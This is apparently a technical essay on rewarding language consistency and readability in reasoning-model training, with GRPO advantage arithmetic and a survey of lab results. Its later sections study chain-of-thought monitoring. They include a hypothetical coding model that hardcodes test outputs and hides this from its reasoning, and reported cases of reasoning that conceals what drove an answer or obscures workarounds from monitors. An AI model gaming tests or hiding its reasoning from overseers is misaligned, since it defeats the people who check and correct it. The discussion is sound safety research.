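A method that needs no training is to start the model's reasoning with a fixed phrase in the user's language. Mofakhami and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-4B and argue that it is no substitute for training. Their results on open-ended writing support this, because the phrase lowered the model's score from 79.9 to 67.7, while training Tiny Aya to reason in the user's language did not lower its score. Their PolyMath results give weaker support. The phrase reduced accuracy from 39.8% to 27.6%, a relative loss of about 31%, while training reduced Tiny Aya's accuracy from 18.6% to 11.1%, a relative loss of about 40%. The two models differ in other ways, but training did not clearly preserve more accuracy on hard mathematics.

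Developers who already have an English reasoning model may prefer to adapt it instead of training again on mixed data. Mofakhami and colleagues tested two ways to do this in a smaller experiment with ten languages. A model trained first on English and then on the other languages often reasoned in the user's language, but it was less accurate and sometimes mixed languages unexpectedly. A model made by averaging the weights of specialists in different languages was the most accurate, but it went back to reasoning in English, apparently because averaging cancelled what each specialist had learned about when to use its language. Mixing all the data from the start gave the best balance between accuracy and reasoning in the user's language. When that model didn't reason in the user's language, it consistently used English.

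## The language consistency reward

A cold start gives a model one language to reason in, but later training on correct answers can still pull it away from that language. For R1, DeepSeek therefore rewarded the choice of language directly. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the language consistency reward as the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

$$R_{\rm language} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

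The reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English, a 400-word chain of thought containing 40 Chinese words scores 0.9. DeepSeek added this score to the other rewards, with no coefficient in the published formula, and applied it to general requests as well as reasoning problems. It does not explain how it chose the target language (presumably the language of the question) or what it counted as a word.

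### How the reward behaves inside GRPO

Suppose four responses to a question are all correct and score 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 for language consistency. Adding 1 point each for correctness gives totals of 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9. Subtracting the mean cancels the correctness reward and leaves +0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.05, so the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as if two answers had been right and two wrong. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so its advantages stay at ±0.05, a tenth of the ±0.5 it would give for two right and two wrong answers.

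As with a tiny length penalty, the size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages GRPO computes here, so they would be the same with scores of 0.999 in place of 0.9. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes this point for groups of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

Correctness dominates when a group contains both right and wrong answers and the language scores are close:

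| Response | Total reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | 2.0 | +1.09 | +0.55 |
| Right, 10% Chinese | 1.9 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, all English | 1.0 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, 10% Chinese | 0.9 | −1.09 | −0.55 |

Being right now counts ten times as much as avoiding the Chinese words. The second response still has a large positive advantage, only a little smaller than if it had been all English, so the update makes its Chinese words more likely. *Decomposer* (2026), which is about turning sheet music into programs, gives the general rule that when a developer adds rewards together before normalising, the one that varies most can dominate the advantage.

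A large difference in language consistency can cancel out a difference in correctness. Under DeepSeek's formula, a right answer reasoned entirely in Chinese and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English both get a total reward of 1.0. In a group with one response for each combination of right or wrong and Chinese or English, these two would both get an advantage of zero.

The language reward also gains influence as the model improves, because groups in which every answer is right become more common. With sixteen responses per question, as in R1's training, a model that is right 70% of the time gets all sixteen right in about 0.3% of groups. At 95% accuracy this rises to 44%, and at 99% to 85%. These groups would contribute almost nothing to the update without a language reward, but with one, GRPO gives them full weight and uses them only to favor responses that kept to the target language.

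A developer can limit this effect by normalising each reward separately, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes, and then adding the results with chosen weights. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for language, the all-correct group would get ±0.1 for language instead of ±1. In the mixed group, the advantages would be +1.1, +0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, almost the same as under GRPO. The method then rescales all advantages across the batch, which leaves their proportions much the same. But if both rewards had a weight of 1, a 10% difference in language would count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in every mixed group.

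### DeepSeek's ablation

DeepSeek tested the reward by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was comparable in the two runs, but on a coding benchmark it was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this small loss in exchange for more readable output.

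The model had already learned from readable examples before the test. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the model used the same cold-start data as R1, and elsewhere describes the distilled models as trained on the 800,000 examples from R1's second round of fine-tuning. Both datasets had been filtered for mixed languages. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can preserve consistency established by fine-tuning, but not that it could make a model like R1-Zero consistent without such fine-tuning. The run without the reward also shows that good examples alone did not keep this model to one language.

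The evidence is also limited because DeepSeek used one small model, about a hundredth of R1's size, and published the results as curves, without a table of scores. It reported no repeated runs, so the slight loss in coding could be due to chance. It also tried only one form of the reward, and the experiment can't show whether a smaller weight would have kept the language just as consistent.

### Other ways to reward language

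Mistral used an all-or-nothing version for its first reasoning models, described in *Magistral* (2025). In preliminary runs without language control, the models' outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. These outputs were coherent, but Mistral did not want users to see them. It translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages and added a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. To check this, it removed formulas and code blocks from each part and identified the language with a fastText classifier.

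This classifier would probably label the 400-word example English despite its 40 Chinese words, so the response would keep the whole bonus. Mistral's version therefore tolerates stray words that DeepSeek's formula penalises. Mistral also avoids the magnification in all-correct groups, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the minibatch. If that standard deviation is 0.4, a group of correct answers, half of which earn the bonus, gets advantages of about ±0.13. Mistral compared this method with dividing by the group's standard deviation and with not dividing, and found no significant difference in accuracy or length. It gave no figures for language in those runs, although language is where a difference seems most likely.

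Others set a threshold or make the language a condition for earning any reward:

- *FEVO* (2025), on financial reasoning, subtracts 0.5 if neither the Chinese share nor the English share of a response reaches a set level.
- *LANG* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the language, the format and the answer are all right. It trains without a KL penalty.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, require the right language, the right format and no repetition before they reward a right answer. A wrong answer that meets these conditions gets 0.1.
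- *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* adds 0.1 to a right answer if enough of its lines are in the target language. The required share starts at 10% and rises in steps to 95%.

These designs rank the same responses differently. The table shows the total reward for a response in a valid format. It leaves out DeepSeek's format reward and assumes *FEVO* adds its two rewards. For DeepSeek, failing on language means no words are in the target language.

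| Design | Right answer, right language | Right answer, fails on language | Wrong answer, right language | Wrong answer, fails on language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Magistral | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| FEVO | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| LANG | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3S | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Progressive code-switching | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under R3S, an incorrect answer in the target language gets a higher reward than a correct answer in another language. This strongly encourages the model to change language, but it also discards everything the model could have learned from the correct answer. Under LANG's rule, if a model reasons about every Thai question in English, all its responses get 0 and the reward provides no training signal, so something else has to get the model to write some Thai first.

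### What it costs in accuracy

Mistral claims that its changes maintained performance on reasoning tasks, but *Magistral* includes no run without the language bonus for comparison. Its larger model scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) on translations into six languages. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may explain the gap, but it also reports a roughly similar gap in the model it started from, which suggests that the weakness was already there. Mistral trained with translated problems, the bonus and a system prompt instruction to use the user's language all at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

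Two studies do include a run rewarded for correctness alone. Both tested small models on MMATH, a set of mathematics problems, in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The first three rows below come from Liu, Wang and colleagues and the last two from *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. The figures are accuracy averaged over the five languages, and a correct answer counts whatever language the model reasoned in.

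| Model | Correctness only | With a 0.1 language bonus | With the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.9% | 32.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% | 55.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.9% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.0% | 31.8% | 38.3% |

The bonus lowered scores by 6 to 11 points, far more than the slight loss DeepSeek reported. But DeepSeek's model only had to keep to a language it already used, while these models had to give up English, in which they reason best. When rewarded only for correctness, they did almost none of their reasoning in the language of the question. So the loss seems to depend mainly on how much the reward has to change the model's behavior. A developer who wants to remove stray Chinese words from English reasoning would probably see a loss closer to DeepSeek's.

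The bonus also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on English questions. With the bonus, 39.7% of responses were both correct and in English, compared with 51.4% before training and 65.8% after training that rewarded only correctness. Because the score combines correctness and language, some of this fall could reflect a change of language rather than a loss of skill.

A bonus of 0.1 does not always work, either. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started from a checkpoint that could already reason in all five languages. After training with the bonus, it answered 38.9% of the Korean problems correctly, but none of the correct responses were in Korean. This is unsurprising, because a bonus of 0.1 is worth as much as ten points of accuracy and the best method in the study reached only 26.2% in Korean, so reasoning in another language gave a higher total reward. By the same calculation, the model should also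 have stopped reasoning in Japanese, but it didn't. The outcome apparently also depends on which responses the model samples early in training.

The last column of the table shows that the studies' own methods recovered most or all of the loss in four of the five models. The design of the reward was not the only reason, because Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained their models to translate questions and to solve them in English. When all six responses to a translated question were wrong, they gave the model the first 200 tokens or so of a correct English solution and let it try again. This produced at least one right answer for 70% to 80% of such questions. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the translation training alone lowered the score from 47.4% to 44.6%.

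The code-switching study is a cleaner test of the reward's design. Its models were first fine-tuned on English solutions in which 30% of the lines had been translated. During reinforcement learning, the required share of target-language lines rose by ten percentage points whenever at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses met the current level. For comparison, the researchers replaced this threshold with a bonus proportional to the share. The bonus was close to DeepSeek's formula, but it applied only to correct answers and was worth at most 0.1. With the bonus, language consistency rose much faster, but accuracy was lower at every step.

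The researchers attribute this to the model changing language before it had learned to reason in the new one. GRPO may have contributed, because under a proportional bonus it magnifies even slight differences between correct answers in the share of text in the target language. With a threshold, all correct answers that pass get the same score, so there is no further pressure to increase that share until the threshold rises.

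*Think Natively* (2025) adds a more ambitious reward, for reasoning that matches the model's English reasoning, as judged by another model. The paper claims that this almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tried the method, M-Thinker, it did not beat the simple bonus by more than a few tenths of a point on either Qwen3 model. They found that Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning already matched its English reasoning closely before training, which left little for the extra reward to improve.

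### Short and padded reasoning

The language reward is a proportion, so ten English words score as well as ten thousand. This matters most on hard questions. Suppose all four responses are wrong. In two of them the model gives up after 50 words, all in English, and in the other two it works on the problem for 2,000 words, 5% of them Chinese. The language scores are 1.0, 1.0, 0.95 and 0.95, and GRPO again gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update trains the model to give up. If the loss also divides by response length, each word of the short responses gets about forty times the weight of a word in the long ones. Giving the bonus only for right answers, as the code-switching study does, removes this problem.

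Padding a response with English raises its score without removing any foreign words. The 400-word example scores 0.9 because 40 of its words are Chinese. Adding 400 words of English filler would raise the score to 0.95, and adding 3,600 would raise it to 0.99. A reward meant to reduce language mixing could therefore cause length growth. Counting foreign words instead of taking a proportion would remove the incentive to pad, but it would penalise long solutions.

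There is some evidence that language rewards degrade text, but not of padding that looks deliberate. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests on AIME problems, 30.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were repetitive after training with the 0.1 bonus, compared with 3.8% after training on correctness alone. That bonus was all-or-nothing, so the model had little to gain from diluting foreign words. The repetition more likely arose because the model was worse at sustaining a long argument outside English. Their own method, which gives no reward to repetitive responses, reduced the figure to 9.8%.

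### Foreign terms, code and fooled detectors

A language consistency reward can penalize text that belongs in a passage, such as formulas, code and names. The Chinese passage used earlier to compare measures of language would score 0.57 if a program counted everything and 0.89 if it ignored these. Rewarding the first score would push the model to avoid code and notation that it needs. This might explain why DeepSeek's model lost a little accuracy in coding but not in mathematics, although DeepSeek gives too little detail to tell.

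Removing formulas and code before counting, as Mistral does, solves much of this. The code-switching study also excludes lines that contain only mathematics from the total. A threshold below 100% lets a response include a few names and technical terms without penalty. *FEVO*'s version is looser still, because it accepts English reasoning about a Chinese question.

Looser checks are easier to pass without staying in one language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* shows an M-Thinker model's response to a Thai question about the reciprocals of odd numbers. The answer is right, but the reasoning switches between Thai, English and Chinese within single lines, and a Thai reader could hardly follow it. The language detector labelled the whole response Thai with a probability above 0.999999. The simple bonus used the same kind of detector and did not produce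 this mixing, so the cause was probably a weak check combined with a second reward that favoured English-style reasoning.

Measuring consistency line by line revealed the damage. The researchers counted a response as successful if it was correct and at least a given share of its lines were in the target language. Raising that share from 80% to 95% lowered M-Thinker's success rate from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the rate for progressive code-switching fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. Testing several thresholds is an easy way to find out whether a model barely meets the language requirement.

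Counting by line can also be gamed, because a model could put all its English into one very long line. The researchers found that the longest lines were somewhat longer than under the other methods, averaging 223 tokens in French compared with 178 for training on correctness alone. But the detector labelled at least 96.7% of these lines as the target language, and a second check by DeepSeek-V3 found mixed languages in no more than 1.6% of them.

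### One language is not enough

Even a perfect detector measures only which language the text is in. "Same as before, flip, so seven, no, other one, five" is entirely English and scores 1, but nobody could check the argument. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as making the output more readable, which must often be true for a reader who knows only one language. However, the ablation measured language consistency and benchmark accuracy, not whether people could follow the reasoning.

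A developer can also add checks for repetition or formatting, but a model can satisfy these without writing clearly. Some researchers object to rewarding the chain of thought at all, because a model may learn to produce reasoning that looks acceptable but no longer reveals how it reached its answer. This risk is fairly mild for the language reward, which constrains word choice more than content.

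## Unreadable reasoning within a single language

A language reward does nothing about unclear writing within one language. Correcting it is also riskier than removing stray foreign words, because a grader usually has to consider what the text means.

### What it looks like

Some unreadable reasoning is only repetitive. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) counted a sentence as redundant if a small embedding model gave it an embedding very close to that of an earlier sentence. By this measure, 16% to 31% of the sentences from DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B were redundant.

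Other reasoning leaves out too much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how three models reasoned about a physics question. Particles with a Lorentz factor of about 20 (a measure of how close they are to the speed of light) reach a detector wall a third of the time, and the question asks what factor would raise this to two-thirds. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one line:

> 20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)

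The answer is right, and a physicist could reconstruct the argument. The particles decay exponentially, so the wall is ln 3 decay lengths away in the first case and ln(3/2) in the second. But the line omits this and relies on an unstated approximation, that the particles move at the speed of light. GPT-6 Astra wrote out the steps without the approximation and got 54.13. The example shows compression but isn't evidence of drift, because the prompt told the models to alternate capital and small letters, and OpenAI thinks Sol used symbols to avoid alternating.

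A single unexpected word can also make reasoning hard to follow. In *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader was puzzled to find "depurate" in a model's reasoning about code, because the word means "to sanitize" and seemed unrelated to the program. After rereading some of the published reasoning, the reader decided that it had been hard to parse largely because of missing context, which is a reason not to read too much into such passages.

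Models sometimes invent words too. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model from the research organisation FutureHouse. While working out the structure of a molecule, ether0 apparently didn't know the name azaleatin, so it wrote "Quercetin-C" to mean quercetin with an extra methyl group. A chemist could work out what this label means, and it let the model refer to the molecule. Other invented chemicals in ether0's reasoning were errors.

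### Can a weaker reader follow it?

According to Roytburg and colleagues, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. Such a judge should catch gibberish, but it could easily miss a skipped step that a weaker reader couldn't fill in.

Roytburg and colleagues tested weaker readers directly. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave the beginning of a successful chain to a small model, Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, and had it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. If $\mu(x)$ is the small model's accuracy after reading the first $x$% of a chain, the score is the average over the set $X$ of cut-off points:

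$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

When a reasoning chain is cut off at every 2% of its length, it scores 42% if the small model answers correctly from the 60% point onwards, and 12% if the small model does so only from the 90% point.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for low redundancy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 |
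| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues say that the most accurate and most concise models rank lowest for transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for transfer utility. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39.

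Longer chains tended to help the small models more, but the ranking stayed fairly similar after controlling for length (a correlation of 0.73), and also after removing the parts of each chain that already contained the answer. R1's chains were among the longest and also among the easiest for a weaker model to use. A developer who adds a length penalty to remove repetition could therefore also remove steps that a reader needs, even if the model can reach the answer without them.

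These results are limited because different things may confuse a small language model and a person, and because the test used only problems that all the larger models solved. The test also compared finished models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made any model's reasoning harder to follow.

### How readability changed in training

ether0 gives more direct evidence of drift. FutureHouse first fine-tuned a Mistral model on shortened reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It then trained seven specialists with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in the right format. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning as great, alright or bad, with instructions to consider formatting, typos and relevance but not whether the chemistry was correct.

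Narayanan and colleagues found that nearly all the reasoning was very good after fine-tuning but got worse during reinforcement learning, especially on three tasks: converting chemical names into structures, changing a molecule's solubility and planning syntheses. The reasoning contained made-up chemicals, Arabic and Cyrillic letters, and text jumbled with brackets, and it sometimes became incoherent. This happened despite a KL penalty five times as strong as R1-Zero's and a reference policy that stayed fixed in most runs.

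FutureHouse then combined the specialists by fine-tuning one model on their correct responses, followed by more reinforcement learning. It did this twice, once using all the correct responses and once leaving out those rated bad. Filtering made the later reasoning only slightly better by the judge's ratings, but human reviewers preferred it, and accuracy rose by a few percentage points. Filtering didn't prevent new drift, though. The judge had filtered out Arabic letters, but the model started using Cyrillic ones during the next stage of reinforcement learning. FutureHouse then added a rule that rejected a long list of foreign scripts.

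Reinforcement learning doesn't always damage form. *$R^3$* (2026) trained a model to reason in words about what a robot should do, and compared checkpoints on 30 scenes. The base model's reasoning followed a clean format in 19 scenes. After an intermediate stage of training it did so in all 30, and this held after reinforcement learning, while average length grew from 563 to 696 characters. The sample is small, and a fixed format is easier to preserve than clear argument, but in a qualitative comparison the reasoning was also more deliberate after reinforcement learning.

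### Why a model might write this way

Unreadable text could be a useless residue of training, since GRPO also reinforces any nonsense in a correct response. It could also be compression, a shorthand that carries real information in fewer tokens. Or the words might hardly matter, because each extra token gives the network another round of computation, and later tokens can use the results. These explanations predict different things:

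| Test | Residue | Compression | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the unreadable passages | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Replace them with filler of the same length | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Have the model restate them in plain English | No consistent meaning | A consistent meaning | No consistent meaning |

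Deleting unreadable text could itself lower accuracy, as could banning English words from QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning, so deleting a similar amount of readable text would be a useful comparison.

Two results from ether0 favour the residue explanation. Filtering bad reasoning out of the training data improved accuracy, and the quality of the reasoning fell sharply on the solubility task, where reasoning brought no clear benefit. But reasoning also brought no clear benefit on completing partial molecules, and that task was not among the worst affected. Narayanan and colleagues only speculate that the lack of benefit and the drop in quality are connected.

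An odd expression may also predate reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word "wait" through several models' training. In OLMo-3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens in the pretraining data, but 4.03 times in the model's output after a later stage that included reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning made inherited uses of "wait" more common in some models, such as Phi-4, but almost eliminated the word in a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 64 examples, from 1.60 uses per thousand tokens to two uses in about 2.5 million tokens. Although "wait" is readable, these results suggest that it is worth checking the training data before attributing an odd expression to reinforcement learning.

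The best evidence for extra computation comes from models trained from scratch. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained some models on correct reasoning from a formal solver and others on reasoning unrelated to the problem. The second group performed about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Intermediate text can evidently help without making sense as an argument. The strange passages in R1-Zero or ether0 may not have worked the same way, because those models started with extensive knowledge of what words mean.

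*Position* (2025) claims more broadly that the text people find hardest to interpret benefits models most. In the experiments it cites, researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and the reasoning users found easiest to follow did not produce the best accuracy. This is a reason to expect some conflict between readability and accuracy, but ether0's results suggest the opposite, so the conflict can't be universal.

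### Readable does not mean faithful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that a developer can block or investigate the response. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, as a monitor, caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

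Monitoring requires reasoning text that is both readable and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write about one thing while computing another. In an extreme example from OpenAI's system card, the prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. GPT-6 Astra wrote clearly about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer without revealing anything about how it had reached it.

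In a less artificial OpenAI test on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification for them. This kind of influence is harder to spot because someone reading the justification would have no reason to suspect that the prompt had affected the answers.

Reasoning can also be complete without being readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Under its instructions, a chain of thought in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Translation could make such text readable, but editing can't restore steps that the model never wrote down. Neither score checks whether the reasoning is consistent with the final answer.

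### Whether to reward the text

Rewarding readable reasoning is the obvious way to keep it readable, but the model may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

Suppose a coding model passes its tests in four responses, each time by copying the expected outputs into the program. In two of them it admits this in its reasoning, and in the other two it describes the code as a general solution. If passing earns one point and admitting to cheating loses one, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update makes the admissions less common but does not discourage the cheating. A developer who sees fewer admissions may conclude that the cheating has stopped.

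A language reward would give the four responses the same score if they were all in English. One can test any rule about form by replacing an honest passage with a misleading one in the same style and seeing whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the rule can't directly reward the deception. Language rewards and most checks for repetition pass this test, but a judge asked whether the reasoning is sound or appropriate would probably fail it.

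Passing the test does not remove all the risk. If a model wrote about its shortcuts mainly in Chinese, a language reward would discourage that text too. The reward alone doesn't determine whether the model would switch to English, which would help an English-speaking auditor, or stop mentioning the shortcuts.

Judges of readability can check content as well as form. FutureHouse's instructions to GPT-4.1 were close to a pure check of form, although they included relevance. An earlier filter, for the examples that started ether0's training, had a judge reject reasoning that used the final answer in its own justification. This makes sense for teaching good chemistry, but it also discards examples in which the model openly works backwards from an answer it already has. The filter removed only a few examples, so it probably did little harm, but it shows that selecting training data can create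 the same pressure as a reward.

There are good arguments that a narrow rule and a content judge differ in risk, but much less experimental evidence. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral reported whether its language reward made misbehaviour harder to detect. A better experiment would train three copies of a model on tasks where cheating is possible, one with no reward on its reasoning, one with a language reward and one with a content judge. Researchers would then compare how often a monitor catches cheating in each copy, using cases of cheating they can confirm by other means.

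Until someone runs that experiment, a light language rule seems a reasonable risk for a developer who needs to read the reasoning. Rewarding reasoning for sounding honest or safe is much harder to justify, because it makes the text less reliable for monitoring.

### What laboratories report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. This is different from readability. Monitorability declined mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out evidence, and more of them were empty or nearly empty, rather than because its writing was unclear.

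On impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", but attributes most of the difference on these tasks to how the monitor separated guilty from innocent reasoning.

OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable because a model that can change the form of its reasoning on request may also be able to change it for a monitor. Presumably the same ability would help it satisfy a grader. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning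 it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

It is unclear why this ability increased. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there were no significant direct grading pressures on the chain of thought, but this does not rule out indirect ones. For example, the same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding a style in the answer could change the reasoning too. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* raises another possibility, that pretraining data now contains many descriptions of laboratories monitoring chains of thought.

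OpenAI's earlier study found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Astra's control over its reasoning text grew particularly during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did not grade the reasoning, as it says, then avoiding grading is not enough to keep the reasoning informative. This does not show that grading is safe, because grading could have made the decline worse.

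Developers who intend to keep the reasoning out of the reward can still expose it to the training signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several cases in which Anthropic did this. One technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time, affected about 8% of the chains of thought for its model Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers should therefore check what the grader receives, for example by inserting a recognisable phrase into some chains of thought and searching the grader's inputs for it.

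OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning remains a core goal, but that auditors also need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept a further decline in that ability past an unspecified limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Training only the summary

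Another option is to reward the reasoning only for its final result and train the model to write a readable summary for the user. DeepSeek did part of this when it applied R1's helpfulness reward only to the final summary. This approach suits users who want a clear solution and aren't interested in the thousands of tokens of reasoning behind it.

An auditor would still need the original reasoning, especially if the developer rewards the summary for pleasing readers. The model may then learn to leave out a guess or present a lucky result as a careful proof. Roytburg and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-5 because the developers provide only summaries of the reasoning, which may differ from the text the model relied on to reach its answer.

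A model's reasoning and its final answers can change in opposite directions, as Astra's did. On the health test where Astra's reasoning hid the influence of the prompt, its final answers acknowledged that influence more often than Sol's did. A developer who read only the final answers would have seen an improvement.

If the same network writes both the reasoning and the summary, training on the summary could still affect the reasoning. Having a separate model write the summary avoids this, provided its reward is never used to train the reasoning model. The developer can then keep the original reasoning for monitoring and compare a sample of summaries with it, looking especially for omitted doubts, shortcuts and outside hints. This works only if someone can still understand the original, so summaries make readable reasoning less necessary for users, but the people checking the model still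 need it.
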